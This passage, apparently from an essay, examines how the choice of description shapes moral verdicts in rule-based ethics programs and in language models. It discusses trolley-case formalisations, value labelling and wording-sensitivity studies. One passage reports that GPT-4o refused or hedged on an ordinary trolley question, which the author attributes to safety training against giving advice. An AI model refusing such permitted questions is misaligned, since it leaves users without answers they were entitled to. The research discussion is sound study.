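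They also proposed a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act, but left it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. They suggested that the same conditions could be used to check an existing system, even a neural network, if that system makes a few parameters available. The checker would then depend on the other system's description of its intentions and the effects of its acts.

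To test whether a bad effect is a means to a later good effect, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect counts as a means. In the footbridge case, the program deletes every statement about the heavy man. Nothing then stops the trolley and the five die, so his death counts as a means to saving them.

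This definition avoids Bennett's objection that the agent needs only the man's body, not his death, because deleting the man deletes both. In this respect it resembles Quinn's proposal to ask whether the agent deliberately involved the victim. But it gives uncertain results for the man stuck in the mouth of the cave. Suppose the programmer writes that the mouth is blocked if the man is in it, and that the explorers survive if it isn't blocked. Deleting the man then unblocks the mouth, and the explorers survive. His death is therefore a side effect, and the explorers have the excuse that Foot thought would make nonsense of the doctrine.

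Another programmer might enter "the mouth is blocked" as a separate fact and add that the dynamite clears it by removing the man. If we then delete every statement about him, the mouth stays blocked and the explorers drown, so his death is a means. Both programmers have described the cave correctly, so the closeness problem recurs as a choice between two ways of writing down why the explorers can't get out.

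Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is far from perfect and becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. This could be a serious problem in medicine. Suppose a drug makes a patient drowsy and later cures her. If we delete every statement about the patient, we can no longer derive that she is cured, so by this definition the drowsiness seems to be a means to the cure. If the programmer instead recorded the good effect as the disappearance of an infection, in statements that don't mention the patient, the drowsiness would count as a side effect.

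### Where the footbridge verdict comes from

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extended such checks from single acts to whole plans, since an act that does harm at first may be a necessary step towards something better. Their "action plan" is a sequence of acts, not a rule with reasons like the thief's. Each problem includes a list of facts and acts, and its writer, "the modeler", assigns each fact and act a number for its moral value.

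In both of Lindner and colleagues' trolley cases, the survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5, while the one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. The totals are therefore the same in both cases: 5 − 1 = 4 if the agent acts, and 1 − 5 = −4 if he doesn't. But the modellers also give pulling the lever a value of 0 and pushing the man a value of −1. Under their deontological principle, a plan is permissible only if none of its acts has a negative value, so the program permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man because of the −1 the modellers entered.

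The principle of double effect can also rule out the push because the harm is a means. Here the result depends on a small decision about the facts. In the published model, the man is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track", so a single fact combines where he is with whether he is alive. We could use two facts instead. The formalism allows us to ask what would have happened if an act had lacked one of its effects, and we can use this question to test whether the harm is a means:

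| How the modeller records the result of the push | Harmful effect we delete | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The man is dead on the track | "Dead on the track" | He stays on the bridge and the five die, so the harm is a means |
| The man is on the track; the man is dead | "Dead" | He is on the track and still stops the trolley, so the harm is a side effect |

The second row is Bennett's argument about the terror bomber in a form a computer can run. If the modeller also calls the act "moving a man" and gives it a value of 0, the push appears to satisfy every condition of double effect. Lindner and colleagues could answer that nobody should model the case this way, because being hit by a trolley and dying are too close to separate. That may well be true, but the modeller has to know it before describing the case.

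Later researchers added explanations to the framework. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), the program can explain that a plan is impermissible because lying is bad. This helps a user find the label responsible for a verdict, but not judge whether the remark was a lie, because the modeller had already named the act "lying".

### Labelling acts with values

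A designer can list the values that each act serves or harms, instead of permitting or forbidding acts directly. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, uses diagrams in which each arrow from one state of the world to another represents an act and is labelled with the values the act promotes or demotes. His example comes from the fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays and has to beg for food in winter.

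If the diagram shows only that the ant has spare food and the grasshopper has none, the ant acts altruistically by giving some away. Once we add how the grasshopper came to be hungry, the same gift can be described as promise-keeping or mercy. If the two had agreed to take turns working, the ant keeps a promise by sharing. If the grasshopper was merely idle, Bench-Capon classes refusing to share as justice, putting off the punishment until a second offence as tolerance, and condoning the offence as mercy. He suspects that too much mercy is a vice, such as weakness or indulgence.

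The designer chooses the values and their order of priority. Suppose our judge's program can recommend five years or seven, and only the five-year sentence has a label:

| Label on the five-year sentence | Order of values | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes mercy | Any | Five years |
| Demotes equal treatment | Any | Seven years |
| Promotes mercy, demotes equal treatment | Mercy first | Five years |
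| Promotes mercy, demotes equal treatment | Equal treatment first | Seven years |

In the first two rows, the order of values makes no difference. A critic who examined only the program's priorities would find nothing wrong in either row, because the designer decided the case by leaving out a label.

Bench-Capon recognises that designers leave things out. If the grasshopper has a gun and the diagram doesn't include it, the ant will refuse to share and will be shot. He proposes letting other agents add arguments while the program is running, so that the grasshopper can tell the ant about the gun. Similarly, a lawyer for one of the thieves who got eight years could object that the judge had treated her client more harshly. This seems an improvement, provided the program ranks equal treatment among its values and has some way to decide whom to believe.

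Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, object that labelling a whole arrow with a value leaves it unclear which fact promotes that value. They instead give each fact a numerical score for each value to which it is relevant. The agent sets a minimum score for each value and may perform an act only if every fact it brings about reaches every relevant minimum.

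Suppose the judge's program sets minimums of 3 for legality, 1 for mercy and 2 for equal treatment. "The sentence is within the statutory range" scores 3 for legality, and "the thief serves less than he might have" scores 3 for mercy. If the programmer records only these two facts, the program allows the five-year sentence. If the programmer also records "the thief serves less than others did for the same offence", which scores 1 for equal treatment, the program rejects the sentence.

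We can now see which fact caused the rejection and argue about whether it deserves its score. But every fact has to pass in this system, so an additional fact can only count against an act. For Ross, a further true description might instead reveal a good feature that outweighed the bad ones. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is strict and mention more lenient versions.

### Learning the weights but not the list

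Designers can have a program learn the weights of reasons from cases instead of inventing them. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) describes a system in which weighted reasons count for and against an act, and other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. The program starts with arbitrary weights, keeps those that give the right answer most often, and alters and recombines them over many rounds. After training on 200 artificial cases involving up to 50 considerations, it gave the right answer in about 90 per cent of new cases.

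It learned only the weights, however. Alcaraz and colleagues assume that somebody has already listed the considerations and stated which of them affect which. In their illustration, you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier and regrets it. You had promised your mother to eat the cake, but she has released you from the promise. With the simplest of their formulas, the calculation is:

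- Eating the cake: 0 for the cancelled promise, plus 2 for your pleasure, makes 2.
- Giving it away: 3 for her hunger, plus 2 for her pleasure, minus 3 for the theft reduced by 2 for her regret, makes 3 + 2 − (3 − 2) = 4.

So you ought to give her the cake. If the list hadn't included regret, giving would have scored 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, and either choice would have been permissible. Training the other weights could not have revealed that her regret was missing. An earlier system, GenEth, learned principles from cases in a similar way. Alcaraz and colleagues explain that experts in the field had first decided which features were ethically relevant.

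### Three levels of action

All these programs receive acts that somebody has already named, such as "steal", "push" or "give". But a language model produces text a fragment at a time, and a program that controls other software sends it commands. Somebody has to match these operations to the kinds of act that moral rules mention.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, distinguish three levels for this purpose, using the example of an AI system that gives therapy:

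- A primitive action is a single operation that the machine carries out directly, such as generating the next few words or dialling a number.
- A macro action is a whole course of action, written as an alternating sequence of states of the world and primitive actions. For example, a patient threatens to hurt himself, the machine dials a number, somebody answers, and the machine reports the danger.
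- A macro action type is a condition that a macro action either meets or doesn't, such as "assess the risk of self-harm". It picks out the set of all macro actions that meet it.

In the terms used so far, a macro action is close to an act-token, and a macro action type is an act-type. A macro action includes the states between the operations, much as a killing, on one view, includes both the movement and the death.

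Jahn and colleagues attach norms to macro action types. Citing Davidson on acts with many descriptions, they note that we have reasons to respect privacy but not to generate a particular string of words. A rule about dialling would not work, because a machine might dial a number either to get help or to pass on a patient's secrets, and it might also get help by sending a message. A rule about the broader act of reporting danger covers both the call for help and the message, and excludes calls made for other reasons.

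The machine still has to act by dialling, so we need to know whether dialling this number now belongs to a permitted type. Jahn and colleagues say that deciding this is not trivial when the results of an action are uncertain, and that it may raise philosophical questions about action. Part of the difficulty is factual, because dialling can't be the start of reporting the danger to the emergency services if the number belongs to a pizza shop, and the machine may have no record of whose number it is.

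A more fundamental difficulty is that an act type applies to a whole sequence of events, but the machine has to choose each step before the rest has happened. Suppose the emergency line answers nine calls in ten. Dialling will then lead to a report of the danger nine times in ten, and otherwise the telephone will just ring. If the machine must be certain that dialling will count as reporting, it may never dial. If a probability of 0.9 is enough for reporting, other types still need a different threshold, because a 10 per cent chance of killing someone would be unacceptable.

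We could replace "report the danger" with "try to report the danger", a type of act that the machine can reliably perform whether or not anyone answers. Portmore did the same when he said that his golfer could choose to tee off but not to tee off without slicing the ball. But the patient needs somebody to come, and a machine that only had to try to report the danger could stop after one unanswered call.

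The judge's case shows a different kind of limit if a machine does the sentencing and its designers want it to treat like offenders alike. The sequence in which it sentences one thief to five years doesn't include the other thieves, so no condition on that sequence can test whether they got five years or seven. The designers could include the court's past sentences in each state of the world, but they would then have to define when two offenders count as alike, and decide whether the definition should mention a dying parent.

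## Do language models judge the act or its wording?

The programs discussed so far can use only the descriptions that their designers give them. A language model reads an account of an act in ordinary words, so whoever writes the account or the question chooses the description, often without noticing. Researchers have changed this wording to see whether the model's verdict changes. The meaning of a changed verdict depends on how the wording was changed.

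Suppose a model reads all the facts about the judge's five-year sentence for the thief, including her compassion and the longer sentences that other thieves got. We then ask whether she acted rightly. We could change this prompt in three ways:

- We could reword it and leave the description alone, for example by asking for "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no".
- We could redescribe the act. One prompt would ask whether she was right to spare the thief some years in prison, and another whether she was right to treat him more lightly than others. Both would include all the facts.
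- We could add a fact, such as that the thief had been caring for a dying parent.

A model is unreliable if mere rewording changes its verdict, but a change in response to an added fact may be just what we want. To test directly whether the level of description affects a model's judgement, a study must redescribe the same act and include all the facts in both prompts. The trolley experiment in which people read about either killing one or saving five did this. None of the following studies of language models isolates redescription in the same way, though one comes close.

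### "Case 1" or "(A)"

The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Kazuhiro Takemoto later put similar dilemmas to language models and reported that most of them, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg repeated his work with Llama 2, a small model from Meta, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025). When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. Swapping the labels between the two scenarios also made a notable difference.

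Oh and Demberg found a related fault in the original data, which distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the two labels. If the young survive more often in "Case 1" than in "Case 2", for example, a model that tends to answer "Case 1" whatever it contains will seem to favour the young. With balanced data, some models showed no significant preference on several characteristics and appeared to choose at random. They also reported high accuracy on scenarios that weren't dilemmas, whatever the prompt.

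These models are now old, but the experiment is a clear case of rewording, because the crash and the description of what the car would do both stayed the same.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder described a more worrying pattern in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Models too often gave the same answer when asked whether they approved of an action and when separately asked whether they opposed it, and they did this far more than people do. If a model answers "no" both times, someone who asks only the first question will conclude that it is against the action, and someone who asks only the second will conclude that it isn't.

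Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a "no" is several things at once. It is a verdict, a word, and an option in a certain place on the page, and a model might be drawn to any of these. Huang separated them by asking ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about twenty established dilemmas, more than 1.35 million times in all. The stories stayed the same throughout. In each, one course of action does harm or breaks a rule for the sake of a greater good. The method works roughly as follows:

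1. Ask whether the model approves of this course and, separately, whether it opposes it, offering "yes" before "no". Take how often it favours the course when asked about approval, and subtract how often it favours it when asked about opposition. A consistent model scores 0. A model that always says "no" scores 0 − 1 = −1, because its first "no" rejects the course and its second accepts it.
2. Repeat this with "no" before "yes". A preference for a word will pull the score the same way as before, while a preference for a position will pull it the other way.
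3. Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and vary what each label means. Any remaining preference for affirming whatever the question proposes is what Huang calls verdict attachment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first and −0.49, calculated from Huang's figures, when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures the model's tendency to choose the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures its tendency to choose whichever option came last. Its verdict attachment was 0.04, which could easily be zero, so the model wasn't especially inclined to reject what the question proposed.

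The result is less reassuring for some newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 in the first step when it did no reasoning, so it would have passed an ordinary consistency check. With neutral labels, however, its verdict attachment was 0.42, the largest in the study. The yes-or-no format had presumably hidden this because the model also tended to avoid the word "yes", which cancelled out the effect. With more reasoning, its verdict attachment fell to 0.22.

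Huang warns that verdict attachment doesn't prove that a model is failing at logic or flattering the user, since the questions express no opinion for it to agree with. Still, a model that tends to affirm both "I approve" and "I oppose" is answering the moral question differently depending on the phrasing, and the label doesn't explain the difference. Huang's results therefore explain the worst cases as effects of word and position, but they don't show that phrasing never affects the moral verdict.

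There is some evidence that models' judgements are steadier than their yes-or-no answers suggest. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, and ratings of the same dilemma varied fairly little when the scale or the wording changed. When models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it, the decisions agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The yes-or-no biases were large mostly where a model rated the two courses almost equally, as one might expect of a person too. But these familiar dilemmas may have appeared in the models' training data, and judgements might be less steady for cases that nobody has discussed.

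Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5, from the summer of 2026, had only small biases at maximum reasoning, but word, position and label together swayed its answers when reasoning was turned off.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

A different kind of change to a question seems to have produced a mistaken finding about how models reason. In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked two OpenAI models, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", and instructed them to answer yes or no. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time. The other model, o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, did so much more often. The researchers concluded that reasoning produces a "utilitarian turn".

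Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the same question to GPT-4o and three other models and then varied it. One version described the scenario instead of assuming the model knew it, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. He did the same with the footbridge case, asking about pushing the person instead of pulling the lever. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 attempts at each version. The last two models listed reason before answering.

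| Model | Lever: "Should I?" | Lever: described | Lever: "permissible?" | Pushing: "Should I?" | Pushing: described | Pushing: "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's low score on the original question came mainly from refusals and unclear answers, rather than moral objections to pulling the lever. It said "no" only 17 per cent of the time. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training that makes the model wary of giving advice. When he removed the request for advice or described the case, all four models favoured pulling the lever, whether or not they reasoned first. The footbridge results fit the claim about reasoning better. When he described that case, the two reasoning models often favoured pushing, and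 the other two never did.

Himmelreich's versions aren't quite equivalent, though he treats them as if they were. Someone who asks "Should I?" wants a recommendation, while someone who asks "Is it permissible?" wants to know only whether an act is allowed. A person can consistently think an act is permissible and decline to recommend it. That might explain why GPT-4o-mini almost never advised pushing but called it permissible 92 per cent of the time. The difference might also be an accident, because the model kept answering "yes" about the lever even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

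Across these versions, he varied the question about the act and how much of the scenario the model had to recall, but not the description of the act. In every version, the lever questions are about pulling a lever. To redescribe the act, he would have had to ask about killing the one person or about saving the five, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

He also found a change unrelated to wording. GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever question 30 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026, but the same version of the model answered yes 14 per cent of the time on 14 March. The rate was stable within each session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had altered the safety filters around the model, though he can't rule out other causes. Anyone who tests one wording this week and another next week could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording.

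### Retelling an everyday quarrel

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses cases closer to what people actually ask than trolley cases, which are short and strange. The cases are 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 decided whether the fault lay with the writer, the other person, everybody or nobody. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten versions and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

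For small edits, the rewriting model removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Other edits retold the whole post from a different point of view. A verdict may also change by chance, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original posts three times and recorded how often a model's verdict changed between runs.

| Model | Posts on which three identical runs disagreed | Verdicts changed by small edits | Verdicts changed by retelling |
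|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits change verdicts no more than chance would, because 7.5 per cent is below the 8.3 per cent of posts on which the models' verdicts varied between runs of the same text. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits. The first column counts a post if any of three runs differed, whereas the other columns compare a single new run with the majority of those three. If only two verdicts are possible for each post, one more run of the unchanged text would differ from the majority between a third and two-thirds as often as the first column suggests, or about 3 to 6 per cent of the time overall. The small edits therefore probably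 had a slight effect, at least on GPT-4.1.

Retelling the posts plainly changed verdicts, but the cause is harder to identify. One version put the story in the third person and called the writer "the main person", and it changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. The other kept the first person and removed only the forum's jargon and conventions. It changed 21.3 per cent, so most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator. Some of the effect may come from the forum's vocabulary, which might lead a model to answer as the forum's members usually do, and some may come from rewriting a whole post instead of one sentence.

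A change of narrator can also be a good reason to judge the same events differently. Someone who describes his own quarrel has a stake in how it is judged, and a sensible reader allows for what he may have left out. An outside narrator gives less cause for suspicion, so his version is stronger evidence of what happened.

Retelling is therefore mostly rewording, with a change in the apparent source of the story. It may also have involved some redescription. If a man "snapped" in the original but "replied" in the new version, the new version has dropped a thick concept and perhaps a fact. The experiment didn't control for such changes, so we can't tell how many verdicts they account for.

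### One more sentence

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short remarks meant to push the verdict one way or the other, and these changed 10.8 per cent of verdicts. Some of the remarks add new evidence rather than redescribe the same facts. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" widens the scope from one act to a pattern of behaviour by telling the model about earlier incidents.

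Other remarks ought to matter less. In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asks him to make her Earl Grey, and he asks whether she is sure. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced the question that ended his post with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four now blamed him, and one called him paternalistic. We learn something about him from his confidence, but it's hard to see how it could make his earlier question to her wrong. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence made the models slightly more likely to blame the writer.

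### How to ask for the verdict

The way van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict also mattered. They compared three structured formats: verdict before explanation, explanation before verdict, and the same instructions moved to the separate message that holds a model's standing instructions. On average, only 67.6 per cent of verdicts matched between any two formats. The description of the quarrel was identical each time, so this again tests rewording, or something even further from the description.

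The researchers conclude that the format changes more verdicts than anything in the story does. The comparison isn't fair, because they tested the formats on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each of the four verdicts. In the full set of posts, 56 per cent of verdicts blamed the other person, and these were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contains a higher proportion of borderline cases. On the unedited posts in that sample, changing the format altered between 22 and 28 per cent of verdicts, about the same as retelling did in the easier full set. Retelling might well have changed more verdicts if it had been tested on equally difficult posts.

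When the models got the post with no instructions, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. They blamed the writer in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent when they had to give a verdict first. About a fifth of the replies without instructions contained no verdict. The verdicts in the rest were hard to identify, since two people who classified a sample of them agreed only two-thirds of the time. Huang had much less trouble with free text, probably because the models in that study had to choose between two definite courses of action.

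Models that reason before answering were not much steadier. Four of them changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the smaller sample.

### Adding reasons to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, deliberately changed things that people think matter. They began with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one of them, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

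- Relational: the hostages are your own family.
- Emotional: you can hear their terrified screams on a recording.
- Consequentialist: killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang".

They tested 22 models, the latest from late 2025, and averaged the results over several ways of phrasing the question and both orders of the options, which removes much of the problem Huang describes. In nearly all the models, the variations made breaking the rule more likely, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that at first strongly favoured keeping the rule shifted about as much as the others.

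The first two variations add or change facts. One makes the hostages your family, which many people think gives you a stronger reason to save them. The consequentialist variation is the closest in these studies to a true redescription. We already knew that killing the leader was the only way to save the hostages, so saying that it could prevent innocent deaths mostly restates this. As in the accordion effect, it stretches the description "kill the leader" to include what the killing would achieve. But the same clause mentions "further crimes by the gang", which is new information, so if a model changes its verdict, we can't tell which half of the clause was responsible.

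The two could easily be separated by having one version mention only the deaths that the original story already implies, and another only the further crimes. A third could extend the description in the other direction, by mentioning that the leader will be dead. Sauter and Schirmer wrote all their variations to favour breaking the rule, and they acknowledge that they had no control with a morally irrelevant addition. The consequentialist versions were also about ten words longer than the originals. The models may have been weighing reasons, but the results would look much the same if they tended to favour whichever option had more said for it.

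A survey of 132 people covered 20 of the dilemmas. All three variations made people more willing to break the rule, by 12 points for the relational version, 10 for the emotional and 8 for the consequentialist. The consequentialist version had the largest effect on most of the models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond to benefits stated in the text, while people respond to feelings and relationships. They may be right, but the three human figures are too uncertain to rank with confidence. The survey also told people to go with their gut feeling, which might have made them pay less attention to a remark about consequences.

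The more secure finding is that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently to added details, or the reverse. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65 per cent of the unaltered dilemmas, the most of any model, while a small model called OpenHermes agreed on only 35 per cent. But when a consequentialist or emotional detail substantially changed people's answers to a dilemma, OpenHermes's answers were more likely than GPT-4o-mini's to change substantially too. To know whether a model would judge our thief as people do, we need to check both whether it agrees with them about thieves in general and whether the dying parent makes the same difference to its judgement.

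### Looking inside a model

All these experiments use a model's answers to infer what it responds to. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead examined which of a small model's internal units became active as it read 54 moral prompts. An automated system had labelled each unit with the topics it seemed to respond to. Some of the most active units were labelled with topics from the story's setting rather than its moral content. For example, a prompt about a lever might activate units connected with levers.

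Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that incidental words change a verdict by activating units of this kind, an effect they call the "vocabulary trap". But a unit can be active without influencing the answer, and a model might use its knowledge of levers to work out what will happen to the people on the track. Testing the hypothesis would require switching the units on or off to see whether the verdict changed. The prompts also varied the machinery and the victims, which changes the facts as well as the words.

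### Finding the facts that matter

Every prompt so far gives the model a story that somebody has already shortened. A prompt about the judge would also be a shortened story, with nearly everything in it relevant. A real court file might run to hundreds of pages and mention the dying parent only once, in a letter from a neighbour.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests of moral judgement in language models skip the hardest part, which is working out which facts matter. People who come across someone injured in the street notice the injury at once and ignore the day of the week. A test that mentions the injury and leaves out the day has already selected the relevant fact for the model. Kilov and colleagues also object to scoring models by how well they predict popular verdicts. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic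 questions would reproduce their mistakes, so we wouldn't call it good at arithmetic.

Kilov and colleagues set five tasks. Given a scenario, a model had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else it would need to know. In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people did this for 12 scenarios from published research. For each scenario, the researchers picked the best of four to six human answers. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and did not have to agree with any particular verdict.

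The models' answers did at least as well as the human ones on every task. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in identifying relevant features, though it was modest. Kilov and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and they added professional philosophers to the comparison. This time several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. They conclude that the usual tests may greatly overestimate how well models reason about morality.

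This experiment bears most directly on how a model arrives at a relevant description, because the model had to pick out the relevant features itself. It doesn't test redescription, since each scenario came in only one version. It also doesn't show for certain that the irrelevant details made the models do worse on the second set of scenarios. The first set had already been published, so the models may have seen it in training, whereas the second set was new. The models might have done worse because they had to search for the relevant features, because the cases were unfamiliar, or both. Giving models the same new scenarios with and without the irrelevant details would help to show which.

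## What can a machine do when true descriptions favour different verdicts?

Suppose a language model has found every relevant fact about the judge's five-year sentence, and a user asks whether she acted rightly. "She spared the thief" and "she treated him more lightly than others" are still both true. The model's designers could have it list the relevant considerations before reaching a verdict, ask the user for missing facts, or give moral theories different weights in different circumstances. They could also choose one policy for all similar requests.

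### Listing the considerations

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, took 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an earlier program for moral judgement. They had GPT-4 write the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and say whether each one supports the act, opposes it or could do either. They then trained smaller models, called Kaleido, on the 218,000 results. Kaleido handles a new situation in four steps:

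1. It generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties.
2. It scores the relevance of each and drops those that score too low.
3. It removes candidates that closely repeat others.
4. It scores how far each remaining one supports or opposes the act.

Three people checked each item in a tenth of GPT-4's data. All three approved the item in 91 per cent of cases, and all three accepted the label "supports", "opposes" or "either" in 87 per cent. When asked to add anything missing, they added something only 0.35 per cent of the time. This low rate is rather weak evidence that the lists were complete, because approving a consideration on the screen is much easier than thinking of a missing one. Kaleido's relevance scores matched people's opinions only loosely, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.31.

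Sorensen and colleagues get a verdict from the list by multiplying each item's relevance by its degree of support and adding up the results. A user can inspect the sum and give a weight of zero to any value she rejects. But the sum can count the same consideration several times. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido listed efficiency in favour and six items against: safety, the right to safety, the right to life, rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws. If every item is fully relevant and counts as 1 or −1, the total is 1 − 6 = −5. If we count safety once and the law once, it is 1 − 2 = −1. If "maximum speed" means the speed limit, the driver is obeying the law, so the legal objection disappears and the total is 0.

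Kaleido's list changes when the facts change. If Leticia kisses Marco, consent might support or oppose the kiss. If he doesn't agree to it, consent opposes it, and if he is sick, health becomes relevant. These variations add facts, so they don't show what happens when we only redescribe an act. Rewording can sway language models, even when both prompts contain all the facts. A question about sparing the thief may well bring up compassion and second chances, while a question about treating him more lightly may bring up equality.

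An obvious remedy is to generate a list of considerations from each description and combine the lists. The designers would then have to merge items that rest on the same circumstance, as we had to with Ross's duties, or the description that produced more items would tend to determine the verdict. They would also have to watch for far-fetched considerations. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten plainly bad acts and ten plainly good ones, and it produced no considerations for the bad acts or against the good ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only twenty easy cases.

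A list of values also leaves open what each value requires. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) divide the remaining work into two steps. The first is to derive a precept for the case from an abstract value, and the second is to check the consequences of each possible act against that precept. In the judge's case, "fairness" might become "give equally guilty thieves the same sentence" or "give each thief what his circumstances deserve". Checking a five-year sentence against either precept is fairly easy, but the results may differ.

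Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 openly available models, leaving out those that reason at length before answering. When the models had to write out their own reasoning, all but one did better at applying a precept than at deriving one. Qwen 2.5-32B, which had the highest overall score, gave acceptable reasoning 97 per cent of the time when applying precepts and 70 per cent when deriving them. These figures are rough, because another model marked the answers and in tests it agreed with human judges only 75 per cent of the time. Galatolo and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that models can identify the possible acts and their consequences, but a model that overlooked the other thieves would fail before it reached either task.

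### Asking for missing facts

Delphi read a short description, such as "offering someone a cup of coffee", and estimated how likely the act was to be bad, acceptable or good. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained another model to ask a question about the act, rewarding it for questions whose answers would push Delphi's verdict in different directions:

1. The model writes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
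2. A separate model writes one answer that should strengthen the usual verdict, such as "a colleague", and one that should weaken it, such as "a toddler".
3. Delphi judges the act again with each answer added.
4. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Delphi's two sets of probabilities. Measured in bits, this is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose Delphi's probabilities for bad, acceptable and good are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the colleague, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the toddler. The divergence is about 0.45. For the question "When did you offer it?", the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for one answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the other, a divergence of about 0.01. The training therefore favours asking who got the coffee.

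For 44 per cent of the trained model's questions, human judges could think of one answer that would support their verdict and another that would reverse it. The same was true of 37 per cent of the questions from a simpler system that always asked "why", which suggests that short descriptions often leave out an agent's reasons.

A rival method was to generate several questions and keep the one whose answers made Delphi's verdicts diverge most. The answers to these questions reversed Delphi's verdict more often (33 per cent of the time, compared with 25), but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35 per cent of the questions. So the questions that most affect a model's verdict aren't always the ones people find most important. If a model is oversensitive to a trivial detail, this method will favour questions about it. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that relying too much on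 Delphi's output can spread its errors.

This approach would help a model that knew only that a judge gave a thief five years, because it could ask why and what other thieves got. But once it knew about her compassion and the longer sentences, the two descriptions would still favour different verdicts, and further questions might not help. The wording of a question also affects the answer. If the model asks the judge "Why did you spare him?", she will probably talk about the thief, but if it asks "Why did you treat him more lightly than the others?", she will have to talk about them too. A model that can name the missing facts when told to, as in the study by Kilov and colleagues, may still give a verdict without asking for them.

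### Adjusting moral theories to the context

Surveys about simple dilemmas can suggest how much weight a machine should give to different moral theories. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the machine should then adjust these weights to its situation. For example, a theory that judges acts by their consequences should count for less when the machine can't predict those consequences.

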